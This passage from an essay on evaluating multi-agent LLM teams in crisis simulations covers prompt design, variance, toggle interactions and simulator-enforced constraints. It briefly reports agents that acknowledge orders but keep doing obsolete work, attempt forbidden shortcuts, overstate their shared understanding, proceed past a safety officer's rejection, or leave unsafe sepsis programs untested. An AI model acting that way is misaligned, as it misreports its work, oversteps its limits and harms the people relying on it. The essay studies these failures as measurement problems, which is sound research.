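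The single-agent comparison used another Gemma model, with 31 billion parameters. Working alone in the same world, the model earned 12.8 per cent of the base reward, while a team of three copies earned 7.3 per cent in the full game on Hard. Some of that drop must come from the rules, because the lone agent faced no penalty for doing a specialist's work. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the drop comes from misunderstandings between agents.

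The coordination score also depends on what the agents know about the game. The same Gemma model scored 0.7 on coordination when it had a full guide to survival and crafting but no explanation of joint actions. It scored 8.8 when it had the rules for joint actions and on-screen cues showing which targets needed several agents. A low score can therefore result from missing instructions, so readers should check the prompt before attributing the score to poor teamwork.

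### Acknowledging an order and acting on it

Even in a scenario that needs a team, a score may not show whether the agents coordinated. Kim and colleagues built several cases to demonstrate this in *When the Plan Changes*. In one of them, the water-repair example, an agent replies "Understood" and carries on with the old job. Their simulator records separately whether an agent acknowledges a notice, passes it on and does the new work.

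Three scripted runs start the same way, with agent A receiving a new order and acknowledging it. In the first run, A then continues the obsolete repair. In the second, agent B does obsolete work because the news never reached it. In the third, an agent tries a forbidden shortcut and the simulator blocks it. A summary of success, completed tasks and acknowledgments would be identical for all three, because each run fails with zero completed tasks and one acknowledgment. The remedies would differ, since the second run calls for a better way to spread news and the third for an agent that respects the rules.

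Kim and colleagues also scripted a team that acknowledges every notice but never changes its plan. It succeeded in 12 of 36 test episodes, all of them in scenarios where the true objective stayed the same. This team would get a perfect score on a benchmark made up of such scenarios. Another script, which spread the news first, completed 35 of the 36 episodes within the normal deadline and all 36 when the deadline was doubled, so every episode could be completed, at least with more time.

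Without help, the small language model tested, Qwen3 4B, failed all three episodes in which the plan never changed, so its failures after a change of plan are weak evidence about coordination. It could acknowledge, adopt or forward a notice when prompted to do only one of these, but when it had to do all three in order, it acknowledged the notice three times.

The researchers then gave the model a list of its unfinished tasks and removed pointless options from its menu. With this help, the model passed the basic checks. In a trial run with a change of plan, its team completed the mission, but the researchers found in the log that the model had started on its own deliveries before notifying both partners. The team's success hid this delay, which could make a mission fail if there were less time to spare. Kim and colleagues therefore made it a rule that pending notices go out first.

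Four versions of the assisted model each ran in four new settings, for a total of 16 episodes. The team succeeded in all four settings with the rule and in only one without it. Of the other two versions, one received a general reminder to coordinate and the other received advice about routes. Both failed in all four settings, so extra text in the prompt doesn't alone explain the improvement. In one setting, the team without the rule sent its first notice a step earlier than the team with it, but one partner had still heard nothing when time ran out, so measuring only how soon the first message went out would have favoured the team that failed.

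Agents' reports about their own teamwork can mislead in the same way. Chen and colleagues ran an investment game in which agents chose between a private return and a larger shared one. When teams of Claude agents with instructions based on collaboration theory grew from the standard size to nine, their stated confidence in their shared understanding rose from 0.81 to 0.86, but the share of investments that went to the group fell from 83 to 64 per cent.

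The 16 episodes are too few to estimate how reliably the rule works, and the rule itself enforces part of the behaviour the researchers wanted to see. Because the model's two partners were fixed scripts, the comparison tests only whether one agent keeps its partners informed. It can't show what happens when the partners are also language models, which may themselves reply "Understood" and carry on as before.

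## Checking what a fixed seed prompt leaves untested

Wang kept each Agent Mars seed prompt the same under every setting to protect internal validity. If the team with shared memory had started from a clearer description of the emergency than the team without it, nobody could have told whether the memory or the description had helped.

With a fixed seed prompt, every result for a scenario comes from a single description of it. If another writer had left out a hint or asked for the deliverables less exactly, a different setting might have won. Running the same prompt 20 times can't reveal this, because all 20 runs share the same wording.

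### What the Agent Mars prompts hand over

Each Agent Mars prompt gives a trigger, tasks, constraints and deliverables, often in detail. The habitat-leak prompt includes the rate of pressure loss (0.2 kPa per minute) and the location of the leak (Ring B). In the oxygen-plant scenario, output has fallen from 24 to 16 kg a day, and the prompt suggests a fouled catalyst or moist feedstock as the cause. The stuck-rover prompt lists three ways to free the rover. In the outbreak scenario, two crew members have a fever and a cough and a third has a stomach complaint after a shared meal, but the first line of the prompt already identifies the problem as an "infectious disease".

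Real responders often have to work out for themselves what has gone wrong. During the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. A seed prompt in the style of Agent Mars would probably include the stuck valve, the falling coolant level and a request for a plan to isolate the valve and restore cooling. A team could answer it well without having to diagnose the fault, which is where the operators failed.

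The prompts leave some questions open, such as where exactly the leak is, or whether malware or a wrong setting caused the suspicious network traffic. But a team can only describe how it would find the answers. In the oxygen-plant scenario, for example, the team must deliver "root-cause hypotheses and quick tests", but the scenario specifies no true cause, so the team's hypotheses can't be checked.

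Each prompt also lists the same four or five deliverables that the checking program looks for. In a real emergency, a team might forget to settle who is in command, but the emergency-response prompt asks for an incident command structure, so a team is unlikely to make that mistake in the benchmark.

Starting with a clear alarm is acceptable for some purposes. One use Wang proposes is rehearsing procedures, and on a real base, monitoring software might well do much of the detection before anyone is called. The prompts suit claims about how a team plans its response after such an alarm, but not about how it handles an emergency from the first odd reading.

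A test can miss substantial weaknesses in a model when the prompt supplies information that the model would otherwise have to fetch. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six open models, each working alone, multiple-choice questions about molecules in five wordings. In one condition, the prompt included the output of a chemistry program that answers the question. In another, the model had to decide to call the program. All six models scored at least 98 per cent when the output was supplied. When they had to call the program themselves, Phi-4 fell to 75 per cent, while the others scored between 92 and 100.

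The models that lost accuracy did so mainly because they did not call the program. A model that called it was right at least 97 per cent of the time. Asked to count the heavy atoms in one molecule, Qwen3-8B called the program under four of the five wordings and answered correctly. The fifth wording showed the molecule before the question, and the model tried to count the atoms itself, ran out of tokens and got the answer wrong. A test that always supplied the program's output would have rated Phi-4 about as highly as the rest. The same logic applies to diagnosing a failing reactor, though looking up a fact about a molecule is far simpler.

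### Test items are a sample

Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Suppose 200 people read 30 animal names and 30 tool names, and on average they read the animal names faster. With so many readers, the difference is unlikely to come from who was tested. It may still come from which words were chosen, since the animal names on the list might happen to be shorter. The psychologist Herbert Clark warned in 1973 against treating the words in an experiment as if they were the whole language.

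In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) found that researchers still seldom heeded the warning. In studies of racial attitudes, for example, photographs of a few people stand for whole groups, so a result may come from those particular faces. Judd and his colleagues recommend a statistical model that treats both participants and stimuli as samples.

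Ignoring the problem can produce many false findings. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulated data to measure how often four statistical tests give false positives. In extreme cases, two common tests gave them at least ten times as often as intended. Correcting for the problem can mean missing real effects, because the two stricter tests were very conservative when the items differed little from one another.

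In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extends the argument to tasks and research sites, and argues that researchers who neglect such variation draw sweeping conclusions that their statistics don't support. In a crisis benchmark, the runs correspond to the readers, and the scenarios and their wordings correspond to the words, so 20 runs of one prompt are like 20 people reading the same word.

### How many scenarios, wordings and runs

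A formula shows how much each kind of variation matters. Suppose a benchmark has nₛ scenarios, nₚ prompts for each scenario and nᵣ runs of each prompt. Let s be the standard deviation of scores between scenarios, p between different wordings of one scenario, and r between runs of one prompt. If all three are random samples, the variance of the average score is

s²/nₛ + p²/(nₛnₚ) + r²/(nₛnₚnᵣ).

The standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is the square root of this sum. An unusually easy scenario raises the score of every run in it, so only more scenarios can average that out. A lucky wording likewise affects every run of that prompt, so adding runs doesn't average it out and reduces only the last term.

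This example uses invented values of s = 0.15, p = 0.08 and r = 0.05, with scores ranging from 0 to 1. With 13 scenarios, one prompt each and 20 runs per prompt, as in Agent Mars, the variance is 0.00173 + 0.00049 + 0.00001 = 0.00223. The table compares this design with others.

| Scenarios | Prompts per scenario | Runs per prompt | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 20 | 260 | 0.047 |
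| 13 | 1 | 200 | 2,600 | 0.047 |
| 13 | 4 | 5 | 260 | 0.043 |
| 52 | 1 | 5 | 260 | 0.024 |

Multiplying the number of runs in the first design by ten barely changes the standard error, while spreading the original 260 runs over 52 scenarios halves it. This advantage doesn't depend on the guess for r, because the last term depends only on the total number of runs, which is the same in both designs.

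Two studies of single models suggest how much scores vary between runs. *L2-Bench* (2026) scores 1,000 language-teaching tasks over three runs each, and differences between tasks account for 85 to 92 per cent of the variance. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs under each of two prompts. On about 80 per cent of the problems, the average model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little variation for repetition to average out. They calculate that even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for a model's score by at most 23 per cent compared with a single run. A team of agents may vary more from run to run, since small differences can grow as the agents respond to each other.

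A large number of runs can still be a sensible choice when new scenarios are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per problem as

√[(within-problem variance × cost of a problem) / (between-problem variance × cost of a run)].

With the assumed values and one prompt per scenario, 20 runs per scenario would be best if a scenario cost about 4,600 times as much as a run. At ten cents a run, each scenario would take about $460 of an expert's time, which isn't absurd. If scenarios cost less, it would be better to use more of them with fewer runs each.

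The right standard error also depends on the claim. The 0.047 applies to a claim about crises of this kind in general. For a claim about only these 13 situations, however they are worded, the scenario term drops out and the standard error is 0.022. For a claim about these exact prompts, only the run term remains and the standard error is 0.003. A reader who sees 0.003 beside a general claim will think the result is far more precise than it is. Zhou and colleagues found a related error in their own data, where treating all the runs as independent made the confidence interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

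### Comparing two settings

Most readers want to know which of two settings is better. The same formula works for this if each scenario's score is the difference between its scores under the two settings, so that s, p and r describe how much that difference varies. The standard error is usually much smaller because a scenario that is hard under both settings no longer adds to the variation. *MARO* (2026), a study of multi-agent question answering, compares its systems this way, question by question.

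Subtracting one setting's score from the other's also removes some effects of wording. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, distinguishes prompts that raise or lower every score from prompts that change how the things being scored rank. A harsh wording that lowers both settings' scores by five points doesn't change the difference between them, though it would still matter to a claim about reliability. A wording that helps one setting more than the other affects the comparison too.

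Wang's results allow this calculation for cross-layer routing. Under strict routing with the default leadership setting, the scenarios take between 27 and 295 seconds, so their average of 75 seconds has a standard error of 23. Cross-layer routing saves an average of 5.8 seconds, which is small compared with that error. Pairing the runs by scenario reduces the standard error to 2.8 seconds and gives a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 0.3 seconds to a saving of 11.9.

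Cross-layer routing was faster in 12 of the 13 scenarios, which would be very unlikely if the routing made no difference. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Daily operations and the science traverse account for 54 of the 75 seconds saved, and the average saving in the other 11 scenarios is only 1.9 seconds. Agent Mars therefore supports the claim that cross-layer routing is usually a little faster, but gives weaker support for any particular figure. Even the first claim assumes that the 13 scenarios are a random sample, although Wang chose them by hand.

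This standard error already reflects some variation in wording, since each scenario has its own prompt. But with only one prompt per scenario, nobody can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the situation, which matters for claims about individual scenarios. In the science traverse, cross-layer routing cut the time from 56 to 30 seconds. That scenario's prompt includes explicit requests for communication windows and for checks by the AI and mapping specialists. The approved direct routes include geology to communications and geology to AI, so they speed up exchanges that the prompt specifies. A prompt that let the geologists decide whom to consult might have produced a smaller reduction.

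### How much does the wording matter?

The value of 0.08 for wording in the example was a guess, and studies disagree about how large the effect is. In *MEMO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six models play each other at Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards, using five prompts that the researchers describe as nearly equivalent. The rules and permitted moves were identical, but pairs of models often swapped ranks when the prompt changed.

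The five prompts differ considerably in style. One puts the player in a gladiatorial arena, another welcomes a "Poker Sage" to a temple, and the others imitate a computer system, a friendly games night and a spy's briefing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that style can affect rankings, but weaker evidence about the effect of small changes in wording. Xie and colleagues also report that results in such games vary a good deal between repeated runs, so some of the changes in ranking may be noise. The players are also opponents, so the experiment doesn't test how wording affects a team that works together.

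Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 different templates. They first scored four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, by the probability each model assigned to the answer options. The models' rankings under different templates had an average correlation of only 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings, and Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent depending on the template. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the average correlation between rankings rose to 0.92.

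On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions kept rankings about as stable as a language-model judge did. Some sensitivity to the prompt template remained after the scoring improved. People marked the answers to a sample of questions from all six benchmarks and found that 27 per cent of the questions had been answered correctly under some templates and wrongly under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48 per cent. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) attributes little of the variance in its results to the prompt, but it compares only three families of prompts.

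Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment helps reconcile these findings because it measured both effects. For each pair of models, they recorded how much the accuracy gap changed across the five wordings. On questions about networks, the median change was 0.25 when they read the answer from the model's first token and 0.05 when they read it from a marked answer line, which fits Hua and colleagues' argument. But on the molecule questions, the median change was 0.17 when the models had to decide whether to call a tool and 0.02 when the prompt supplied the tool's output. Better scoring can't remove this effect, because the wording changed what the models did.

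The effect also depended on the interface. On the molecule questions, it disappeared for the models tested when they could call tools in their built-in format, or when a different description of the tools led them to call a tool almost every time. Sometimes the effect came mostly from a single clause. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of tool calls on the network questions varied by 69 percentage points across the wordings, but by only 9 points after the researchers removed the answer-format instruction.

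Both effects could occur in Agent Mars. Rewording the prompt might change the failure count just by changing which headings the checker finds. It might also change whether one agent asks another for information, which would affect the time and the number of messages no matter how well the checker worked. Running each scenario with a few reworded prompts would show whether either effect is large.

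### New scenarios and famous accidents

Rewording a prompt doesn't change the situation it describes, so researchers need scenarios that nobody used to design the team to find out whether a result holds in other crises. Wang printed all 13 prompts, which makes the benchmark easy to inspect, and invites others to contribute more. But since publication, developers have been able to adjust their teams to these texts, and newer models may have read them in training. Organisers can guard against both problems by keeping a set of scenarios private until the test.

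Choosing recent material is an easier precaution. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 newest public problems as of the day they collected them, and later dropped one for incomplete data. They note that this limits contamination (test material appearing in a model's training data) but can't rule it out.

A scenario generator like the one behind CREW-Wildfire's maps can produce as many scenarios as researchers want, but it varies only what its designers thought to vary. Fifty-two generated wildfires may differ in slope and wind and still all begin with a correct report of the fire. Researchers could count them as 52 scenarios when making a claim about wildfires of that type, but not when making a claim about crises in general. The evacuation study by Gonella and colleagues has 450 starting positions but only nine maps, and positions on the same map probably have a lot in common. An analysis that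 treats all 450 as independent would understate the uncertainty about results on new maps. Statisticians handle this with clustered standard errors, which allow for similarity within each group.

Real accidents are attractive as scenarios because investigators have often established the cause. But the best-documented accidents are probably also the ones that appear most often in models' training data. A model given the instrument readings from Three Mile Island may recognise the accident and recall the stuck valve without diagnosing it from the readings. Its success would then be poor evidence that it could diagnose an unfamiliar fault. The same doubt applies to the disaster-response benchmark built from 45 actual disasters, although its agents must at least analyse images and maps of the events.

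Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) faced a similar trade-off in *HumanStudy-Bench*, which had language models act as participants in 12 classic social science experiments. They chose well-known studies because independent replications had confirmed the human results, but models are likely to have seen such studies in training. Even so, the models matched the human findings only to a limited and inconsistent degree. Having read about an event evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as expected, so researchers can't assume that a famous case inflates the score.

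Benchmark designers can test whether a team is relying on its memory of a real accident by changing the case. In an altered Three Mile Island scenario, the plant would have another name, the relief valve would work properly, and a leak elsewhere would produce similar readings at first. A team that reads the instruments carefully should do about as well as it did on the original, provided that the new fault is no harder to find. If a team keeps trying to close the valve, it is probably remembering the accident.

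## Checking what the runtime toggles isolate

Wang's toggle comparisons are experiments that change one setting and keep the prompt, agents and model the same, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from that setting. Studies of real organisations can rarely isolate one factor nearly as well. For example, a control room that lets specialists phone each other directly probably also has different staff and equipment from one that doesn't.

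The comparison measures only the effect of a setting as the software implements it, with every other setting unchanged. To draw conclusions about shared memory or leadership in general, a reader has to know what else changed along with the setting and which fixed conditions might have affected the result.

### Settings that change each other's effects

Agent Mars has six settings. Routing, leadership, backup operators, voting and translation have two options each, and memory has three (off, basic and shared), which makes 96 combinations. Wang's result tables cover nine. Four of these combine each routing rule with each way of choosing a leader, and the other five each change one further setting. Wang turned backup operators off only under strict routing, and varied memory, voting and translation only under cross-layer routing.

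Testing so few combinations saves a lot of work, since all 96 would take 24,960 runs at 20 runs per scenario. But it can miss an interaction, which occurs when the effect of one setting depends on another. The invented example below shows the percentage of runs in which a base keeps its life support working.

| Routing | Memory off | Shared memory | Effect of shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 70 | +20 |
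| Cross-layer | 75 | 65 | −10 |

Under strict routing, the engineers hear little from other layers, so they learn things from the shared notes that they would otherwise miss. Under cross-layer routing they have already heard this information, and the notes mostly clutter their prompts. A researcher who tests memory only under cross-layer routing will therefore conclude that it does harm. A researcher who starts from strict routing without memory and tests each change separately will find that memory adds 20 points to the survival rate and cross-layer routing adds 25. But with both changes, the base survives in 65 per cent of runs, fewer than with either change alone.

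Effects like these occur in practice. In coding tasks, *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) found that agents did better with their own memories than with a shared one, apparently because sharing let an agent retrieve experience that a teammate had stored while doing a different job. *Agents that Matter* (2026) reports that improving an agent's prompt raised success on programming tasks by 8 to 10 per cent when agents worked independently or under a central agent, but that the gain stayed within 2 per cent in decentralised teams.

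Agent Mars allows one check for an interaction between routing and leadership, because Wang ran all four combinations. In nine of the 13 scenarios, choosing the leader to suit the scenario saved time under both routing rules. In the other four, whether it saved time depended on the routing rule. In the dust storm scenario, for example, a specialist leader saved 1.5 seconds under strict routing but added 4.2 seconds under cross-layer routing, though differences this small may be noise.

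Testing whether memory and routing interact would require only one more combination, strict routing without memory. Wang already has results for shared memory under both routing rules and for no memory under cross-layer routing. The additional combination would take 260 runs, or roughly five and a half hours at 75 seconds each.

Researchers who suspect several interactions can run a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) studies a system with four components that can each be on or off. It tests eight of the 16 combinations, chosen so that the effect of a single component can't be confused with an interaction between two others. However, this design can't distinguish some interactions from one another.

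### Effects built into the simulator

In Wang's runs, there were fewer failures on average with backup operators than without them in all 13 scenarios. At least part of this improvement follows from the simulator's rules, because the software makes the handover itself and counts every asset left without a controller as a failure.

Suppose each operator has a 5 per cent chance of being offline, independently of the others. Without backups, the expected number of uncontrolled assets is 22 × 0.05 = 1.1. With one backup each, it is 22 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.055. Neither number depends on what the agents write or whether they communicate at all.

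Wang states the assumption of independence openly, but it is optimistic, because a radio blackout, an infection or a fire in one module can easily take an owner and a backup offline together. If r is the chance that the backup is offline when the owner is, the expected number of uncontrolled assets becomes 22 × 0.05 × r.

| Chance that the backup is offline when the owner is | Expected assets without a controller |
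|---|---|
| 5% (independent outages) | 0.055 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 40% | 0.44 |
| 100% | 1.1 |

If a backup has a 40 per cent chance of being offline when the asset's owner is, backups prevent 60 per cent of the losses instead of 95 per cent, and the base loses control of eight times as many assets as it would if operators went offline independently. Some pairs of operators in Agent Mars might well go offline together. The radio engineer owns the communications satellite controller and the network engineer owns the relay drone, and each is the other's backup. If a storm cut off both engineers, the base would lose control of both links.

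Some of the improvement may still reflect what the agents did. Runs with backups were also faster in every scenario, which doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Wang's software records uncontrolled assets separately from missing deliverables and rule violations, so one can check which of the three fell. Handover would test coordination if the agents themselves had to notice that the reactor engineer had gone silent, agree who should take over and tell that person what the reactor was doing.

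Aids that help agents use the simulated world can also dominate a comparison. In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), a team searched for 35 victims. It rescued all of them both with messages (731 steps on average) and without (718 steps). When the researchers removed the navigation aid, the team rescued only 14, which mainly shows that the agents couldn't find their way around without it.

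### More messages mean more computation

Wang tried the voting procedure in six scenarios, where it added two to six messages to the average run. In the emergency response scenario, the average failure count fell. The vote may have helped the agents agree, but the extra messages also gave them more chances to supply a missing deliverable, because each message is another call to the model.

One way to separate these explanations is to give agents the extra computation without the communication. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) includes a control condition in which each agent gets three private model calls per round and a memory update, but no messages or feedback from others. The equivalent for Agent Mars would be to let the agents privately reconsider their plans as many times as the vote requires.

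A third condition can also show which part of a change matters. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested whether nine agents would share out work better if each had a private number in its prompt. Because any number might have had an effect, each agent got a different number in some groups and the same number in others. Groups running on one model, Sol, completed an average of 7.25 of eight jobs with different numbers, 6.00 with no number and 5.12 with a common number. The improvement came from the difference between the agents, since giving them all the same number lowered the average.

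Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits a team's advantage over a single answer into two parts:

team − single answer = (team − best single-agent result at the team's budget) + (best single-agent result at the team's budget − single answer).

The effect of coordination is the difference between a team's score and the score of a majority vote over the same number of separate answers. In one study from the *PACE* audit, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, so debating seemed to add 4.5 points. But a majority vote over five separate answers was right 74.7 per cent of the time. The extra answers can therefore account for the whole gain, and debating scored 3.2 points lower than voting.

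The team and the single agent don't always need exactly equal resources. If a single agent with no more resources does as well as the team, the team's organisation has added nothing. Showing that the organisation helps requires the team to beat a single agent that had at least as many resources.

With matched computation, whether teams outperform single agents depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four team designs on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations. Team performance relative to a single agent ranged from 81 per cent better on financial analysis, which agents could divide among themselves, to 70 per cent worse on planning problems whose steps depended on one another. They also proposed a rule of thumb that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time.

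Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested this rule under a fixed budget. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Either a single agent served the customer, or three copies of the same model split the job: one planned and talked to the customer, one read and changed the database, and one advised on company policy.

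The three agents shared one token limit per conversation, which Yang and Shi based on the single agent's use. The limit counted only tokens the agents wrote. In a pilot, the single agent had read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on total tokens would mostly have penalized the team for giving several agents the same prompt.

Averaged over 12 combinations of model and company, the team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's (95 per cent interval: 12 to 44 points). In the two cases where the 45 per cent rule predicted a benefit, the team's rate was 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the limit, the team at best matched the single agent's success rate, while using 5.5 times the single agent's median number of tokens.

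Some of the loss may come from a flaw in this team. The planner did not have the specifications of the database agent's tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orders it received exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. Their result is good evidence against using this team for customer service, but weaker evidence about a team whose planner has the other agents' tool specifications.

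Crises may also differ from customer service in ways that favour teams. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* reports an exception to its main finding. When the researchers replaced 70 per cent of the input tokens with random ones, a team working in sequence beat the single agent on the same budget. A team might have a similar advantage in an emergency with badly garbled reports, though random tokens only crudely imitate such reports.

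### Changes that no organisation could make so cleanly

In Agent Mars, a researcher can transfer command of a science expedition from the base commander to a geologist by changing one parameter, and all the agents accept the new leader at once. On a real base, the geologist would need training and formal authority, and some of the crew might keep taking their questions to the commander. The benchmark therefore measures the effect of the new structure but not the time and effort needed to get people to adopt it.

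Two studies from autumn 2026 test organisational changes of this kind and give some idea of how far results on one task apply to another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program can meet both goals with these data, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Either one agent did the job, or a project manager divided it among eight programmers. Each arrangement ran about 30 times per model.

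Programs written by teams generally missed more sepsis cases than those written by single agents. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 lower with Opus 4.7, and 35 lower with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 lower with Opus 4.1 and 1 lower with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. They used a language model to record from the transcripts whether any agent had tested the finished program, whether any had noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Averaged across the models, single agents had a 24-point advantage, which shrank to 4 points in a regression that controlled for these three behaviours.

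This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Runs were not randomly assigned to test the program or not, so some other difference between them could explain both the testing and the score. The model that labelled the transcripts was also given each run's final result, which may have influenced what it looked for, even though it had to quote evidence for every label.

The remedies are better evidence because the researchers assigned them. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, nor did having agents review each other's work. A general reminder to care about safety therefore doesn't explain the lead's success.

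*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people who share a resource. It compares a coordinator, one agent that handles everyone's requests, with a team in which each person has a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios cover four environments: a budget of model tokens shared by researchers, a queue for merging code before a release, a fully booked clinic, and group orders and bookings. The study tested up to five models, usually with 20 runs per scenario.

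The coordinator did better than the team in every environment. With Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result on the token budget, compared with the team's 30 per cent, and 92 per cent on the merge queue, compared with the team's 81. In the clinic, it both found timely appointments for urgent patients and rebooked the patients they displaced in 84 per cent of cases, compared with the team's 71. A lack of computation doesn't explain the team's lower scores, because it processed about 3.4 billion of the 5.4 billion tokens that all the arrangements used in one pass through 74 of the scenarios.

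Switching messages on had opposite effects in two of the environments. In the token-budget environment, Opus 5 teams achieved 7 per cent of the best result without messages and 30 per cent with them. In the clinic, they succeeded in 81 per cent of cases without messages and about 70 per cent with them. The clinic's agents could also read shared patient notes, so they had another way to exchange information. A researcher who tested only one of these environments could have concluded either that messages help or that they hurt, depending on which one they chose.

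Both studies also tried appointing a lead, but the role's name and powers differed between them. The first three rows of the table below come from Srinivasan and colleagues, and the other three come from Paliskara and colleagues.

| Task | Power given to the lead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis program | May change any file for safety | Large gain on average, but uneven for two of five models |
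| News recommender | May change any file for safety | Helped inconsistently without the safety document |
| Ten consulting proposals | Independent authority over ethics | With Opus 4.1, better than a single agent |
| Token budget | Directs or advises the other agents | Better than no lead at every team size |
| Merge queue | Announces which change to drop | Close to the best result, but Opus 5 did about as well without a lead when told the priorities |
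| Group orders and bookings | Only the lead may place the order | About the same as no lead |

The last row depends on a control that is easy to leave out, a rerun with nothing changed. Paliskara and colleagues reran bookings that teams had previously got wrong. With Opus 5, 45.5 per cent of them came out right in the unchanged rerun. The figure was little higher, at 47.4 per cent, when only a lead could place the order. A software check that stopped agents from ordering before they had read their messages raised it to 73.1 per cent.

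The explanation for the gap generalizes less well than the remedy. On the news recommender, where agents had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, though it had the largest on sepsis. Testing, noticing and fixing problems explained part of the gap consistently for only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so their results don't show whether other developers' agents would respond to a safety lead the same way.

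Not every organisation could adopt these remedies, either. People who share a token budget or a booking may work for different employers, and a coordinator would need all of them to hand over their files and priorities. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a shared workspace may have no team lead. Even if someone can appoint one, the announcement may not reach everyone. Researchers could test this by naming the lead partway through a run and letting some agents miss the message.

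## Checking which constraints the simulator enforces

A bad plan can fail because of a constraint such as a radio blackout if the simulator enforces it, but if the constraint is only stated in the prompt, the plan just has to mention it.

The dust-storm scenario in Agent Mars shows the difference well because the team must ration scarce battery power. The weather station forecasts a storm in 18 hours, with optical depth (a measure of how much light the dust blocks) rising from 1.2 to 2.8. The team must switch off non-critical equipment and reserve power for life support and communications. One of the team's four deliverables is an energy budget. The prompt gives the constraints as "limited storage; reduced solar input".

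The dust-storm scenario doesn't give the battery's capacity, the base's consumption or the length of the storm, so the agents presumably have to make these up. They can roughly estimate the lost sunlight from the optical depth. With the Sun overhead, the direct beam falls to e^(−1.6), or about a fifth, of its earlier strength, though scattered light makes up part of the loss. But Wang doesn't describe a battery that the budget draws on. A program checks that the required sections are present, and the dust-storm runs averaged 0.05 failures under every combination of routing and leadership.

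A simulator could enforce the constraint with one sum, repeated for every hour of the storm:

charge after the hour = charge before it + energy generated − energy used.

Suppose the battery holds 600 kWh, the storm lasts 48 hours, and the base generates 15 kW throughout (invented figures). A plan that uses 40 kW drains the battery by 25 kWh an hour, so the power fails after 24 hours. A plan that uses 25 kW leaves 120 kWh in the battery when the storm ends. Both plans would pass a check for whether an energy budget is included, although only the second keeps the crew alive.

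Agent Mars does enforce some constraints, mainly organisational ones.

| Constraint | Example in Agent Mars | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | A spacewalk crosses a 20-minute radio shadow | Enforces the permitted routes, but has no explicit model of bandwidth, dropped messages or delay |
| Time | The team plans the first 30 minutes of an emergency | Records how long the software ran, which has no effect on the base |
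| Resources | Battery storage is limited during a dust storm | Checks that the plan includes an energy budget |
| Physics | Cabin pressure falls by 0.2 kPa a minute | Has no continuous physics or sensor noise |
| Faults | An operator goes offline | Hands the asset to the backup, or leaves it without a controller |
| Human approval | The safety officer rejects a step | Logs a violation if the agents carry out the step anyway |

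Wang leaves models of bandwidth, dropped messages and delay to future work. The violation log is supposed to record any plan that breaches a scenario's constraints, but it can't detect a plan that overdraws the battery, because the simulator doesn't model the battery's capacity.

In Agent Mars, the safety officer is also an agent, so approval takes only as long as generating a reply. A real officer might be asleep, overloaded or out of radio contact. Wang lists fatigue and workload among the human factors that Agent Mars leaves out. The reactor benchmark NRT-Bench uses fixed rules in place of a human approver.

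A constraint that appears only in the prompt still tests whether a team plans for it. A team that forgets the radio shadow will probably write a poor communications plan, and a checker may notice. The result can support the claim that the team planned for a blackout, but not that it could work through one. A reader with access to the software can find out which claim applies by submitting a plan that breaks the constraint, such as one that allocates twice the available power, and seeing whether the score changes.

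### The same share of lost messages, a different result

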